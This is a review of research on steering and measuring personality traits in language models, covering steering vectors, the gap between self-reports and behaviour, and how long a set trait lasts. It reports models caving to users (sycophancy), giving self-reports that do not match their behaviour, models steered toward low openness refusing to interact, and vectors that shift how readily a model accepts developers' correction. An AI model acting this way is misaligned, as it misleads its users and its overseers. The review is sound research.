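All nine agentic traits, which include being resourceful, goal-oriented, curious and ethical, were natural in both models, and their scores hardly changed. This is partly because a trait that already scores 95 can gain at most 5 points. But this limit can't explain why some scores fell. Steering gpt-oss-20b towards empathy lowered its empathy score by 8 points, and steering it towards staying calm with a distressed patient lowered its score for that trait by 15.

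The word "natural" also describes only what the models wrote, because the agentic questions asked how the model would proceed in an imagined task, such as one in which a teammate stops working near a deadline.

The models' defaults matched a psychologist's judgement on 16 of the 17 clinician traits. The psychologist, who had not seen the results, marked seven traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. Six of the desirable traits were natural in both models, and none of the undesirable ones were. The seventh desirable trait was an exploratory stance, which the models did not show strongly by default and the psychologist thought desirable only in moderation. Another psychologist might have drawn up a different list.

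Most of the largest effects of steering were on behaviour that a company would normally train out. In Qwen3-8B, the five biggest gains were for exaggeration, rudeness, rigid adherence to a checklist, making things up, and over-identifying with the patient. In gpt-oss-20b, exaggeration had the largest gain (45.5 points), followed by a playful, creative teaching style (39.8 points), and sycophancy was fourth. The teaching style was also steerable in Qwen3-8B, which is encouraging for developers building models for novelists.

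Zai and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. Their models started with high scores on most thinking styles, and steering never raised a score by more than 10.8 points out of 100. It could lower scores much further. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, steering could raise the score for one style from 81.6 to only 92.4 but could lower it to 39.7.

The labels are approximate. Moving the gain threshold to 5 or 15 changed up to ten of them per model, although almost all the agentic traits were still labeled natural. Zeng and colleagues also did not try adding random vectors of the same length, so some of the steering effects may come from disturbing the model's activity in general rather than from the trait's direction.

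The most practical result may be that a short test can often predict the outcome of a full search, which took around ten hours on one graphics processor per trait. The test consisted of asking the unsteered model 20 to 40 questions and checking whether it scored at least 70. This predicted the final label for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Developers can therefore use the test to check whether a trait can be strengthened before they run a full search.

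### Steering two traits at once

A product usually needs more than one trait. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards each of the 171 possible pairs of the 19 general traits, with both vectors at the highest strength. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. In a dominant pair, one trait stayed above 50 while the other fell by more than 20 points. In a destructive pair, both fell by more than 20 points.

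| Pair | Number | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Steering toward two traits at once eliminated both in a third of the pairs of steerable traits. This never happened in pairs that included a natural trait, probably because the model shows that trait even without the vector. Conscientiousness was apparently one of the natural traits, along with agreeableness and wordiness. The experiment used only the highest steering strength, so weaker steering might have preserved both traits in more pairs.

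Vectors in destructive pairs were more similar on average than those in constructive pairs. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.24, compared with 0.13 in constructive pairs. Similar vectors therefore did not combine more safely, so developers have to test each combination.

Even a single Big Five vector changes several traits. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B up and down on each trait, and GPT-4o-mini rated the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the difference in Llama's ratings between steering up and steering down, first with the original vectors and then with all five made perpendicular to one another.

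| Steered trait | Original: effect on it | Original: largest side effect | Perpendicular: effect on it | Perpendicular: largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | neuroticism −3.5 | 2.9 | neuroticism −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | neuroticism −2.9 | 2.9 | agreeableness +2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | neuroticism −3.1 | 3.0 | neuroticism −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | conscientiousness +2.8 | 3.7 | neuroticism −3.1 |
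| Neuroticism | 3.1 | agreeableness −3.1 | 3.2 | agreeableness −3.1 |

The side effects were about as large as the intended effects. Most of them remained even when the vectors were made perpendicular to remove overlap, the most obvious possible cause. This change also made the text less fluent. Two vectors overlap when they point in similar directions, so a push along one is also a push along the other. In the two-number example, an agreeableness vector of (2, 2) would overlap with the openness vector (3, 1).

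Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the models learned the traits together because they occur together in the training text. Writing that sounds curious often sounds friendly and calm too. Even when the trait vectors are perpendicular at one layer, steering with one can still change other traits, because all the later layers process the changed activity. The judge may add to the apparent overlap if it also associates curiosity with friendliness.

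Ministral showed similar side effects, but the neuroticism vector barely changed its neuroticism (0.7). The rise in agreeableness is the main concern for the hospital, because a vector meant to make the assistant more careful could also make it more likely to give in to an insistent doctor.

There are two proposed ways to deal with interference. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains each new vector on activity that the earlier vectors have already shifted, and reports much better control of several traits at once than without this step. Zai and colleagues extract a single vector for a combination of two styles, using characters who score high on both. When they tried to rebuild these joint vectors from the two single-style vectors, the part they could not reproduce was on average 0.38 times as long as the joint vector in Llama and 0.35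 times as long in Qwen. Adding two single-style vectors therefore misses something about the combination, but Zai and colleagues have not tested how much this affects behaviour.

### Why a direction can detect a trait but steer it weakly

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five inventory as 406 fictional characters. They then used linear regression to find the direction in each layer's activations that best predicted a character's score. These directions detected traits well, cleanly separating adjectives for the high end of a trait from adjectives for the low end, even though the adjectives were not used to find the directions.

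They were less useful for control. When the model had to pick five statements about itself from a list of ten, steering could move its choices from introverted to extraverted. But when the prompt already described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect. It also changed little in open-ended answers, such as a reply to an unhappy customer. At steering strengths above 0.4, the model produced gibberish.

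Activity that merely accompanies a trait is enough to detect it, but steering requires activity that produces it. Regression picks out any activity that predicts the trait score, and some of that may be a by-product of the trait. *The Steerable Self* reports results consistent with this. In small Llama models, adding activation vectors raised trait scores by about 25% at the best layer, while steering with directions trained as detectors did not work reliably.

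Frising and Balcells suggest other explanations. A Big Five trait is an average of quite different habits, and the model may not represent that average along a single line. Their method may matter too, because they added the vectors only at the last word of the prompt, while Zeng and colleagues added theirs throughout the reply.

Steering can still have an effect when the model is also given a prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to answers that accept correction from its developers. The probability was 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a prompt, 0.83 with a steering vector and 0.93 with both. For sycophancy, however, the vector slightly lowered the probability it was supposed to raise, from 0.63 to 0.60. Products almost always have a system prompt, so developers need to test a vector with that prompt in place.

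### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Bas and Novak compared steering with a plain instruction ("You are...") on their 50 behaviours, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B in four of their five categories.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
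| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results varied in the fifth category, style and format. Steering could produce double spacing but was often worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector can shift a model's tendencies but can't supply knowledge. A model needs to know about radium to play Marie Curie convincingly, and a prompt with her name elicits that knowledge in a way that a steering vector does not.

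Steering and prompting scored almost equally on personality traits, but steering damaged the replies much more. Averaged over all the behaviours, relevance was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and coherence was 49.3 compared with about 88. Relevance matters because a pharmacist can't use a reply that sounds careful but ignores the medication order. Settings that were too strong may have lowered the steering averages, but the comparison of methods in *FATE-5* also found that steering made dialogue unnatural, and *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) reports that steering a model towards low openness can make it refuse to interact at all.

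Bas and Novak name fine-tuning as a third method but report no results for it. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the same multiple-choice examples they used for their vectors. Fine-tuning worked well on similar questions, and steering pushed three of the seven behaviours further in both directions. The sycophancy training did not carry over to open-ended answers, but the sycophancy vector did. This favours steering, but the model is old and the training data contained only the letters A and B as answers.

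### Using vectors during training

Vectors can also help train a trait into the model, so that it needs no steering afterwards. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common problem with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers and training favours the ones with the highest reward, so a desired behaviour that the model never shows cannot be rewarded.

Their method has two stages. In the first, a stronger model rewrites 200 of the model's answers in two opposite styles, and the difference in activity gives a vector. In the second, the model answers each question several times at different strengths, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Each answer earns

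reward = correctness + a × strength

where a sets how much the behaviour counts. If a is 1 and a correct answer earns 1 point, a correct answer at strength 0.3 earns 1.3, a correct answer without steering earns 1.0, and a wrong answer at strength 0.3 earns only 0.3. Training then makes the unsteered model more likely to write answers like the best ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B. They trained the model to give expert-level explanations of its answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions from many subjects. Its expertise score rose from 26.3 to 64.3, and its accuracy rose from 44.0% to 75.4%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with an added reward for expertise reached an expertise score of only 30.6 and an accuracy of 63.5%.

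In another test, closer to the hospital's problem, the researchers added misleading statements to the questions and pressed the model to agree with them. The original model answered 23.6% of the questions correctly, and the trained model answered 64.2%. An assistant that has to resist a confident but mistaken doctor needs this kind of independence, although exam questions are very different from medication orders. Zhang and colleagues caution that the method depends on a good vector, so everything that can go wrong in steering can also go wrong here.

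### Where steering is worth using

Steering is most promising for a trait that the model can show but lacks by default. The novelists' developers could measure how playful their assistant is by default. If the score is low, they should try a prompt first, because it may work as well as steering with less damage to the prose. If that isn't enough, they could try a vector at modest strength.

The hospital's developers have less to gain from steering because their model probably already sounds conscientious. A vector would add little and could cause side effects such as greater agreeableness. Zeng and colleagues advise against using steering directly in medicine and other high-stakes fields without expert review, human oversight and further testing.

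Monitoring suits the hospital better than steering, because measuring activity along a vector doesn't change the model's output. Its developers could score every reply for sycophancy and alert a pharmacist if the score rises while a doctor is pressing for approval. Frising and Balcells tested their detectors on adjectives, so the developers would have to check on real conversations that the score rises when the assistant gives way. Even a good detector would not replace checking the orders, because an assistant can misread a dose without becoming more sycophantic, and the monitor would miss that error.

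## Whether a model's reported traits predict what it does

The hospital's developers want their assistant to catch dosing errors, so a high conscientiousness score is useful to them only if it predicts careful checking. Researchers test for this link by giving the same model a questionnaire and a behavioural task, which scores what the model does or chooses, and comparing the results.

### What to expect from people

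Even in people, a personality trait only weakly predicts any one kind of behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes two benchmarks from psychology: the correlation between a broad trait, such as one of the Big Five, and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20, while the correlation between people's stated intentions and their later behaviour is about 0.47.

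Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that is associated with the trait or intention, which is 4% for traits and 22% for intentions. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone who is above average on a trait has about a 56% chance of being above average on the behaviour, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. For intentions the chance is about 66%.

If a model's reported conscientiousness had a correlation of 0.20 with its error checking, its self-reports would therefore predict its behavior as well as people's do, but the hospital would still learn very little from the score.

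### Twelve models and four kinds of behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire about self-regulation (self-control and sticking to goals), and four tasks adapted from psychology. Six of the models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The other six were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

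| Behaviour | What the model had to do | One link that psychologists find in people |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | choose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, when a bad card costs points and ends the game | conscientious people take fewer risks |
| Implicit bias | assign words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups | open people show less bias |
| Honesty | answer a factual question, rate its confidence, then rate it again when shown the answer | conscientious people are less overconfident |
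| Sycophancy | answer a moral dilemma yes or no, then answer again after the user takes the other side | agreeable people conform more |

The researchers scored honesty in two ways, by whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy and by whether the two confidence ratings agreed. They ran everything 27 times, three times for each combination of three short system prompts and three temperatures.

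About 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The 24% is well above the 5% expected by chance at the usual significance threshold, though it may be inflated because repeated runs of one model are not fully independent. The models' reported traits were therefore probably related to their behaviour, but not in a predictable direction. Across all the models, higher reported conscientiousness went with more overconfidence, the opposite of the human pattern. Higher reported agreeableness went with more sycophancy in the large models and less in the small ones. A developer can't use a score if a high value predicts better behaviour in some models and worse behaviour in others.

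Some large models did better. Counting all links, significant or not, Qwen3 235B matched the human direction 82% of the time, GPT-4o 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%. Only Qwen's figure was clearly above chance. These percentages measure only the direction of a link, so a model could score well even if every link were too weak to be useful.

### Prompts that changed the report

Han and colleagues then tried to set a trait with prompts such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." They fitted a logistic regression to estimate how well a score predicts whether the persona prompt was present. Its coefficient, β, is zero if the score doesn't help predict this.

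For reported agreeableness, β was 3.95, so an increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (e^3.95). For sycophancy, β was 0.03 (p = 0.67), which multiplies the odds by only 1.03. The first analysis also controlled for the other trait scores, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is very large. The sycophancy coefficient was significant in one of the three prompt styles tested, where it was as high as 0.32.

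Developers who want a friendlier assistant may be glad that the prompt did little to make it more sycophantic. The result for the second persona is more worrying for the hospital. That persona used words such as "disciplined, organized, focused", which are similar to what the hospital's developers might write. It sharply raised the models' reported conscientiousness (β of 4.2 to 4.8) but did not detectably change how many cards they turned over.

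### Asking about the behaviour itself

Two things other than a real gap between report and behaviour could explain these results. The Big Five may be too broad to predict behaviour in a card game, and Han and colleagues gave the questionnaires and the tasks in separate conversations, so the model's earlier answers were not in its context. Kocielnik and colleagues tested both explanations.

They replaced the Big Five with a questionnaire based on psychologist Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior. According to the theory, the best predictor of an action is the intention to do it. That intention depends on whether the person thinks the action is a good idea (attitude), feels that others expect it (subjective norm) and believes they can do it (perceived control).

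Each item names a particular behaviour, setting and period. In one, the model rates from 1 to 7 whether it intends "to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" in the card game over the next 20 rounds. The Big Five Inventory instead asks whether the model is someone who "does a thorough job", without specifying which job.

Each questionnaire had two versions describing contrasting policies. For sycophancy, one described using independent judgement and the other described deferring to the user when uncertain. The 27 settings and two policies produced 54 pairs of scores per model for each task.

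The 11 models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.1, Phi-4 and Mistral Large. The table shows the average correlation between a model's reported traits and its behaviour. The Big Five column gives the correlation for the better of two relevant traits, where a positive number means the correlation runs in the direction expected from people.

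| Task | Big Five, same conversation | Planned behaviour, same conversation | Planned behaviour, separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Implicit bias | −0.03 | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

Within one conversation, models' answers to the planned-behaviour questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.40 with their behaviour on the first three tasks, which is in the range found between people's intentions and their behaviour. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three showed a significant relationship, when about four would be expected by chance, and only one of the three was in the expected direction.

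In the implicit bias task, when a model reported a stronger intention to sort words without bias, its sorting tended to be more stereotyped. Kocielnik and colleagues had included this task as a check, because people's automatic associations are also largely outside their deliberate control. Including the task lowers the average correlation to 0.25.

Testing in separate conversations is closer to real use, because the hospital's assistant won't have a completed questionnaire in its context when an order arrives. In these tests, the link for sycophancy disappeared. The link for honesty mostly survived, but much of it came from Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had correlations of 0.86 to 0.97. Seven other models had correlations of 0.15 or less. Across all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the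 best model in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

For the last column, the researchers gave each model 30 characters to play, including a former Olympic discus thrower and a TV set designer. The models' self-reports became more consistent across conversations in three-quarters of the combinations of model and task. But none of the nine models that had lost the link regained it, and it weakened in the two that had kept it. Being a discus thrower doesn't imply a particular level of confidence in a factual answer, so these results are weaker evidence about traits chosen for a job than those from Han and colleagues' prompts.

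### Common cause or priming

A model's report and its behaviour can agree for two different reasons. One is a common cause, a tendency from training that affects both, so they should agree even in separate conversations. The other is priming, where the model's answers are still in the prompt when it makes its choice and influence that choice. In that case, the agreement disappears if the answers are removed.

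Priming had a very strong effect on sycophancy. In a fresh conversation, the models switched to the user's side on 55% of the dilemmas on average. They switched on 0% after answering a questionnaire about independent judgement, and on 43% after answering one about deferring to the user. The models were not instructed to behave consistently with their answers.

Even a Big Five questionnaire, which doesn't mention moral dilemmas, lowered switching to 17% and raised the average number of cards turned over from 8.9 to 13.2. Having a model answer almost any questions about itself seems to change how it behaves next.

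For implicit bias, by contrast, the models' sorting hardly changed whether or not they answered a questionnaire first, so priming can't explain its negative link with their reports. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training changed what the models reported about bias more than it changed their associations. Safety training would then be a common cause of both, but it would make the reports misleading.

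If the hospital's developers ask their assistant whether it resists pressure and then test it in the same conversation, they could see no sycophancy in a model that normally gives in half the time. They should give the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. They could also use priming deliberately by keeping a statement of intent in the system prompt, but they would then have to test the assistant with that prompt, and a questionnaire score would add little.

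### Steering choices in games

Steering can change choices as well as descriptions. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) made a persona vector for altruism from Qwen2.5 7B's answers to 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charity and helping colleagues. They then used the vector to steer the model while it played games about money. GPT-4.1 mini rated how altruistic each answer sounded, and the researchers separately recorded what the steered model chose.

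In the Dictator Game, the model has $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave an average of $15 without steering and $55 at a steering strength of 3. The steering vector came from everyday dilemmas, so its effect carried over to a new kind of situation, as a trait's effect should.

Instructions to help others even at a personal cost also made the model more generous. They had more effect than the adjectives in Han and colleagues' persona prompts, perhaps because they described the choice the model would face. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show whether that was the reason.

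The model's wording changed more than its choices. In the Apology Game, the model has already cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay back. As the trait setting rose from strength 0 to 5, the model's altruism rating tripled, but its payment rose by only 50%.

Steering with a vector for forgiveness raised the model's forgiveness ratings in every game, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. In some games, the other player had already kept all the money the model had entrusted to them. Under strong steering, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it tended to sympathise with the other player and focus on what it might gain by investing. A small payment after a betrayal isn't necessarily unforgiving, but a developer who read only the ratings would not know that payments had fallen.

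Steering away from altruism was also unpredictable. Below a strength of −2, the model's offers in two of the games rose instead of falling. Sun and Zhang tested one small, old model in games with a single decision. The model that rated the answers had also helped select the examples for the vector.

### Are the tasks fair tests?

A weak link between trait and task may mean that the task is a poor test of the trait. The card game is open to this objection because it has a best answer. In one round of Kocielnik and colleagues' version, each good card earns 15 points and two of the 32 cards are bad. A bad card wipes out the round's gains and costs another 75 points. For k cards, the expected score is

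(chance of no bad card) × 15k − (chance of a bad card) × 75

The expected score is highest, at about 34 points, when a player turns over seven cards. A model that calculates this should turn over seven cards whether it describes itself as cautious or bold, so the game partly measures arithmetic.

The sycophancy task uses moral dilemmas with no agreed answer, so a model that changes its mind may be showing reasonable doubt. The task doesn't test whether an assistant would resist a false claim, such as a doctor insisting on a wrong dose.

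*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) argues more generally that researchers often use tasks without first checking that the tasks reflect the trait, or use tasks that still closely resemble a questionnaire.

Better-matched tasks have not removed the gap between what models report and what they do. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used data from people to pair each facet of personality with one behavioural task. In most of the 14 models tested, an assigned persona showed more consistently in self-reports than in decisions. A prompting method narrowed the gap in 12 of 13 models, so developers may be able to reduce it.

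*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) matched tasks to the questionnaire even more closely, using test scenarios written from the questionnaire statements. Within a single model, agreement with a statement still predicted behaviour inconsistently. For several traits, the statements a model endorsed more strongly went with lower behaviour scores, which a poor choice of task can hardly explain.

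### What can 27 settings of one model show?

Reported traits can correlate with behavior only across respondents whose traits differ. Kocielnik and colleagues mostly compared a model with itself at different temperatures and under slightly different system prompts, which may not change its traits at all.

Their own checks suggest that this was a serious problem for the Big Five. When they repeated the questionnaire in another conversation under the same settings, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.01 for openness and 0.03 for conscientiousness. The small differences in these scores were almost entirely noise, which can't predict behaviour. The near-zero results for the Big Five are therefore weak evidence about whether a real difference in conscientiousness would affect what a model does.

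The 30 characters produced more real variation, at least in openness, where the correlation between repeats rose to 0.61. The correlation between openness and risk-taking in the same conversation rose from 0.06 to 0.21, close to the benchmark for people. This increase may be due to chance, and the other Big Five links stayed weak, but it suggests that the first comparison was unfair to the Big Five.

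The planned-behaviour results may overstate how well a model's intentions predict its behaviour. For example, a model might give the independent policy a 6 and behave independently after that questionnaire, then give the deferential policy a 3 and behave only slightly deferentially after that one. Its 54 pairs of scores would form two clusters, and a line between them would give a high correlation even if stronger intentions didn't predict behaviour within either cluster. The honesty, sycophancy and bias results looked like this, and behaviour varied smoothly with intention only in the card game. The average of 0.40 is therefore not directly comparable to the 0.47 for people.

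The hospital's developers, by contrast, want to choose between versions of an assistant. Kocielnik and colleagues think self-reports can help to choose between models, but their evidence for the Big Five is weak. Of the eight pairs of trait and task, two showed a significant link across the 11 models, and one of those was the opposite of what was expected. Models that reported more conscientiousness tended to score better on honesty, but with so few models the result could easily be due to chance. In Contreras's larger comparison of 25 models, self-reports had almost no correlation with people's ratings of behaviour.

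### Do newer models do better?

Most of the models in these studies are much less capable than those of December 2026, and Han and colleagues tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The larger models in their study did somewhat better, so the gap between what models report and what they do might have closed since.

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. It tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks in 17 areas, including one covering homes, vehicles and devices. The models could search the web, run code and question a simulated user. A judge model, Qwen3.8-27B, then classified each model's behaviour on 23 points, including whether it stated its assumptions and when it asked questions.

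The models had consistent habits. When the researchers split the tasks in half and described each model's behaviour separately on each half, they could match the two descriptions of the same model about 90% of the time. This leaves the question of whether a model can report its own habits correctly.

Fourteen of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered multiple-choice questions about their specific habits. These should be easier to report than broad traits, but the models' answers matched their most common behaviour only 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, at 69.6%, and Claude Opus 5 got 56.5%.

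Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest score, 34.8%, even though it had shown the strongest link between report and behaviour in Kocielnik and colleagues' same-conversation tests. So a model that describes itself accurately on one set of tasks may not do so on another.

Song and colleagues also tried to change the models' habits. They told Gemma 4 31B to adopt its least common behaviour on each of the 23 points, which is a hard test. The average frequency of these behaviours rose from 3.6% to 23.0%, but the effect varied greatly. Telling the model to use plenty of decorative symbols raised their use from 16.5% to 98.4%, while telling it to cite sources throughout the answer raised that behaviour only from 4.1% to 6.6%.

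Training the smaller Gemma 4 12B on records of Claude Opus 5 doing the tasks also did little to make it behave more like Opus. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour, its similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training, 0.601 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.607 after DPO.

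## Whether a set trait lasts

Suppose the hospital's developers have an assistant that checks orders carefully on the day they test it. In real use, conditions will change. Doctors will word the same request in different ways, conversations will grow long, some users will write in another language, and the supplier will eventually replace the model.

These changes can affect a trait in two ways. Random variation raises it on one occasion and lowers it on the next. Drift moves it in the same direction every time a condition occurs. The level measured on one occasion is then

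measured level = original level + drift + random variation

Averaging over n independent runs divides the typical random error by √n but does not reduce the drift. Suppose the assistant's carefulness falls by 5 points late in long conversations, and single measurements vary by about 10 points. The average of 100 late measurements will be about 5 points below its starting level, give or take 1. If the developers take all 100 measurements at the start of conversations, they won't see the drift.

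### Repeated runs

The simplest way to check whether a trait lasts is to ask the same questions again. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives Big Five Inventory scores for three OpenAI models, each measured 20 times. On conscientiousness, GPT-4o averaged 4.12 out of 5 with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average) of 0.32, and GPT-5 averaged 4.69 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning affected the spread of scores but hardly changed the averages.

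In some models, a set trait may change with the sampling temperature. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on the BFI-2 and found that neuroticism and extraversion shifted with temperature. Developers who change this setting should measure the trait again.

Those scores describe the models' default characters. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested assigned characters in *Stable Personas*. They told seven models to play someone with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or gave them no persona. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.2, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B. Two ADHD symptoms, inattention and disorganisation, are close to the opposite of conscientiousness, though ADHD itself isn't a Big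 Five trait.

Each model described a typical workday and filled in a 12-item symptom questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36. Three LLM judges, who did not see the persona instructions, rated the description on the observer's version of the same questionnaire. The researchers repeated this 50 times for each combination of model, persona and prompt wording.

The personas were largely stable. Models playing the high persona reported an average of 29.0, with a standard deviation of 2.6, and those playing the low one reported an average of 1.2, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The choice of persona accounted for 92% of the variation in self-reports, while differences between runs under identical conditions accounted for only 7%. The 92% is so high partly because the chosen personas were so far apart.

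The moderate persona was less steady, and its steadiness varied by model. The standard deviation of its self-reports was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.25 for GPT OSS 120B. Developers who want their novelists' assistant to be fairly but not extremely open may therefore get a less consistent character than if they had asked for an extreme.

Results can also change over time. Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?* describes a study in which models took personality tests on two occasions. Llama 3 and GPT-4o answered more consistently than GPT-4 and Gemini.

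### Reordered and reworded questions

*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the effects of small changes in a test. Its testing framework, PERSIST, covered 29 models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Claude families. Those with published sizes had between 1 billion and 671 billion parameters.

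The models answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 27-item Short Dark Triad one question at a time, usually with their earlier answers still in the conversation. The researchers put the questions in 250 different orders and reworded each question 100 ways. In most experiments they set the temperature to 0, so nearly all the variation in answers came from their changes.

They scored variability as the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same question across runs. The table shows what affected it.

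| What changed | Effect on the spread of answers |
|---|---|
| Larger model | smaller, but still above 0.3 in models with over 400 billion parameters |
| Reasoning before answering | larger in GPT-OSS, Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude |
| Earlier answers kept in the conversation | larger in the 19 models under 50 billion parameters, smaller in the four above |
| Questions reworded as well as reordered | no clear change in the 19 smaller models, larger in the four bigger ones |
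| Questionnaires rewritten for language models | no clear change |
| Persona of a Buddhist monk | smaller |
| Persona of someone with schizophrenia | larger |

For example, a model that answers 4 to a question in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. If such changes were independent across questions, they would mostly cancel out, and a trait score averaged over nine questions would have a standard deviation of only 0.1. They may not be independent when earlier answers stay in the conversation, because one unusual answer can influence those that follow.

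Surprisingly, reasoning did not make answers steadier. Tosato and colleagues think that a model writes a different justification each time, which leads it to a different answer. Reasoning also generally raised the probability that GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models gave to the answer they chose. A model can therefore be very confident in each answer but answer differently on different runs, so its confidence is a poor check on its consistency.

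Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour, and warn against relying on them in healthcare. Their evidence is too narrow to support such a broad conclusion, because they measured only how consistently models answer questionnaires and did not test tasks such as checking prescriptions. A small spread in questionnaire answers is also hard to interpret, because the larger models gave more extreme answers, and a model that nearly always answers 5 will show little spread however it behaves elsewhere.

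A product usually has one system prompt, so any effect of its wording is present in every run instead of varying randomly between runs. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues wrote their moderate persona in three ways that were meant to be equivalent. The models' average self-report was 21.1 when the prompt described symptoms in words, 19.3 when it paraphrased that description and 15.1 when it used ratings from 1 to 7. A developer who tested only one version, however many times, would not learn that another gave an average score as much as 6 points different.

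### Long conversations

In their second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had the same seven models talk about their workday for 18 turns. The other speaker, also a language model, asked simple questions and offered no opinions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, each model filled in the questionnaire again and the judges rated everything it had written so far.

| Persona | Self-report at turns 6, 12 and 18 | Judges' rating at turns 6, 12 and 18 |
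|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2, 28.4, 28.4 | 17.5, 15.3, 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8, 17.1, 16.8 | 13.2, 11.7, 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| None | 14.9, 15.2, 15.3 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.8 |

Judges rated the high persona a fifth weaker at turn 18 than at turn 6, while the models' descriptions of themselves did not change. The drop was 5.5 points for GPT 5.1, 4.8 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ratings also became more spread out, so random variation grew along with the drift.

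A developer who checked only by questionnaire would conclude that the persona had lasted. The persona instructions are still in the prompt at turn 18, and the model can use them to answer the questionnaire. Its replies in the conversation depend on those instructions and probably also on the many turns of ordinary talk that came after them.

The hospital's developers could make this mistake by giving their assistant a conscientiousness questionnaire at the start and end of a shift. The instruction to be careful is in its system prompt both times, so its answers may well match even if it has stopped opening patients' records. Giving the questionnaire every hour would only make the developers more confident in the mistaken conclusion that the assistant is still careful.

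Some of the fading may not be real. The conversation may have moved to topics that gave the models less chance to show symptoms, or the bland partner may have given them little reason to. The judges may also rate long texts differently from short ones, and they agreed with each other less as the conversations grew longer. Five psychologists' ratings closely matched the judges' on 20 texts, but those texts were single descriptions from the first experiment, not conversations.

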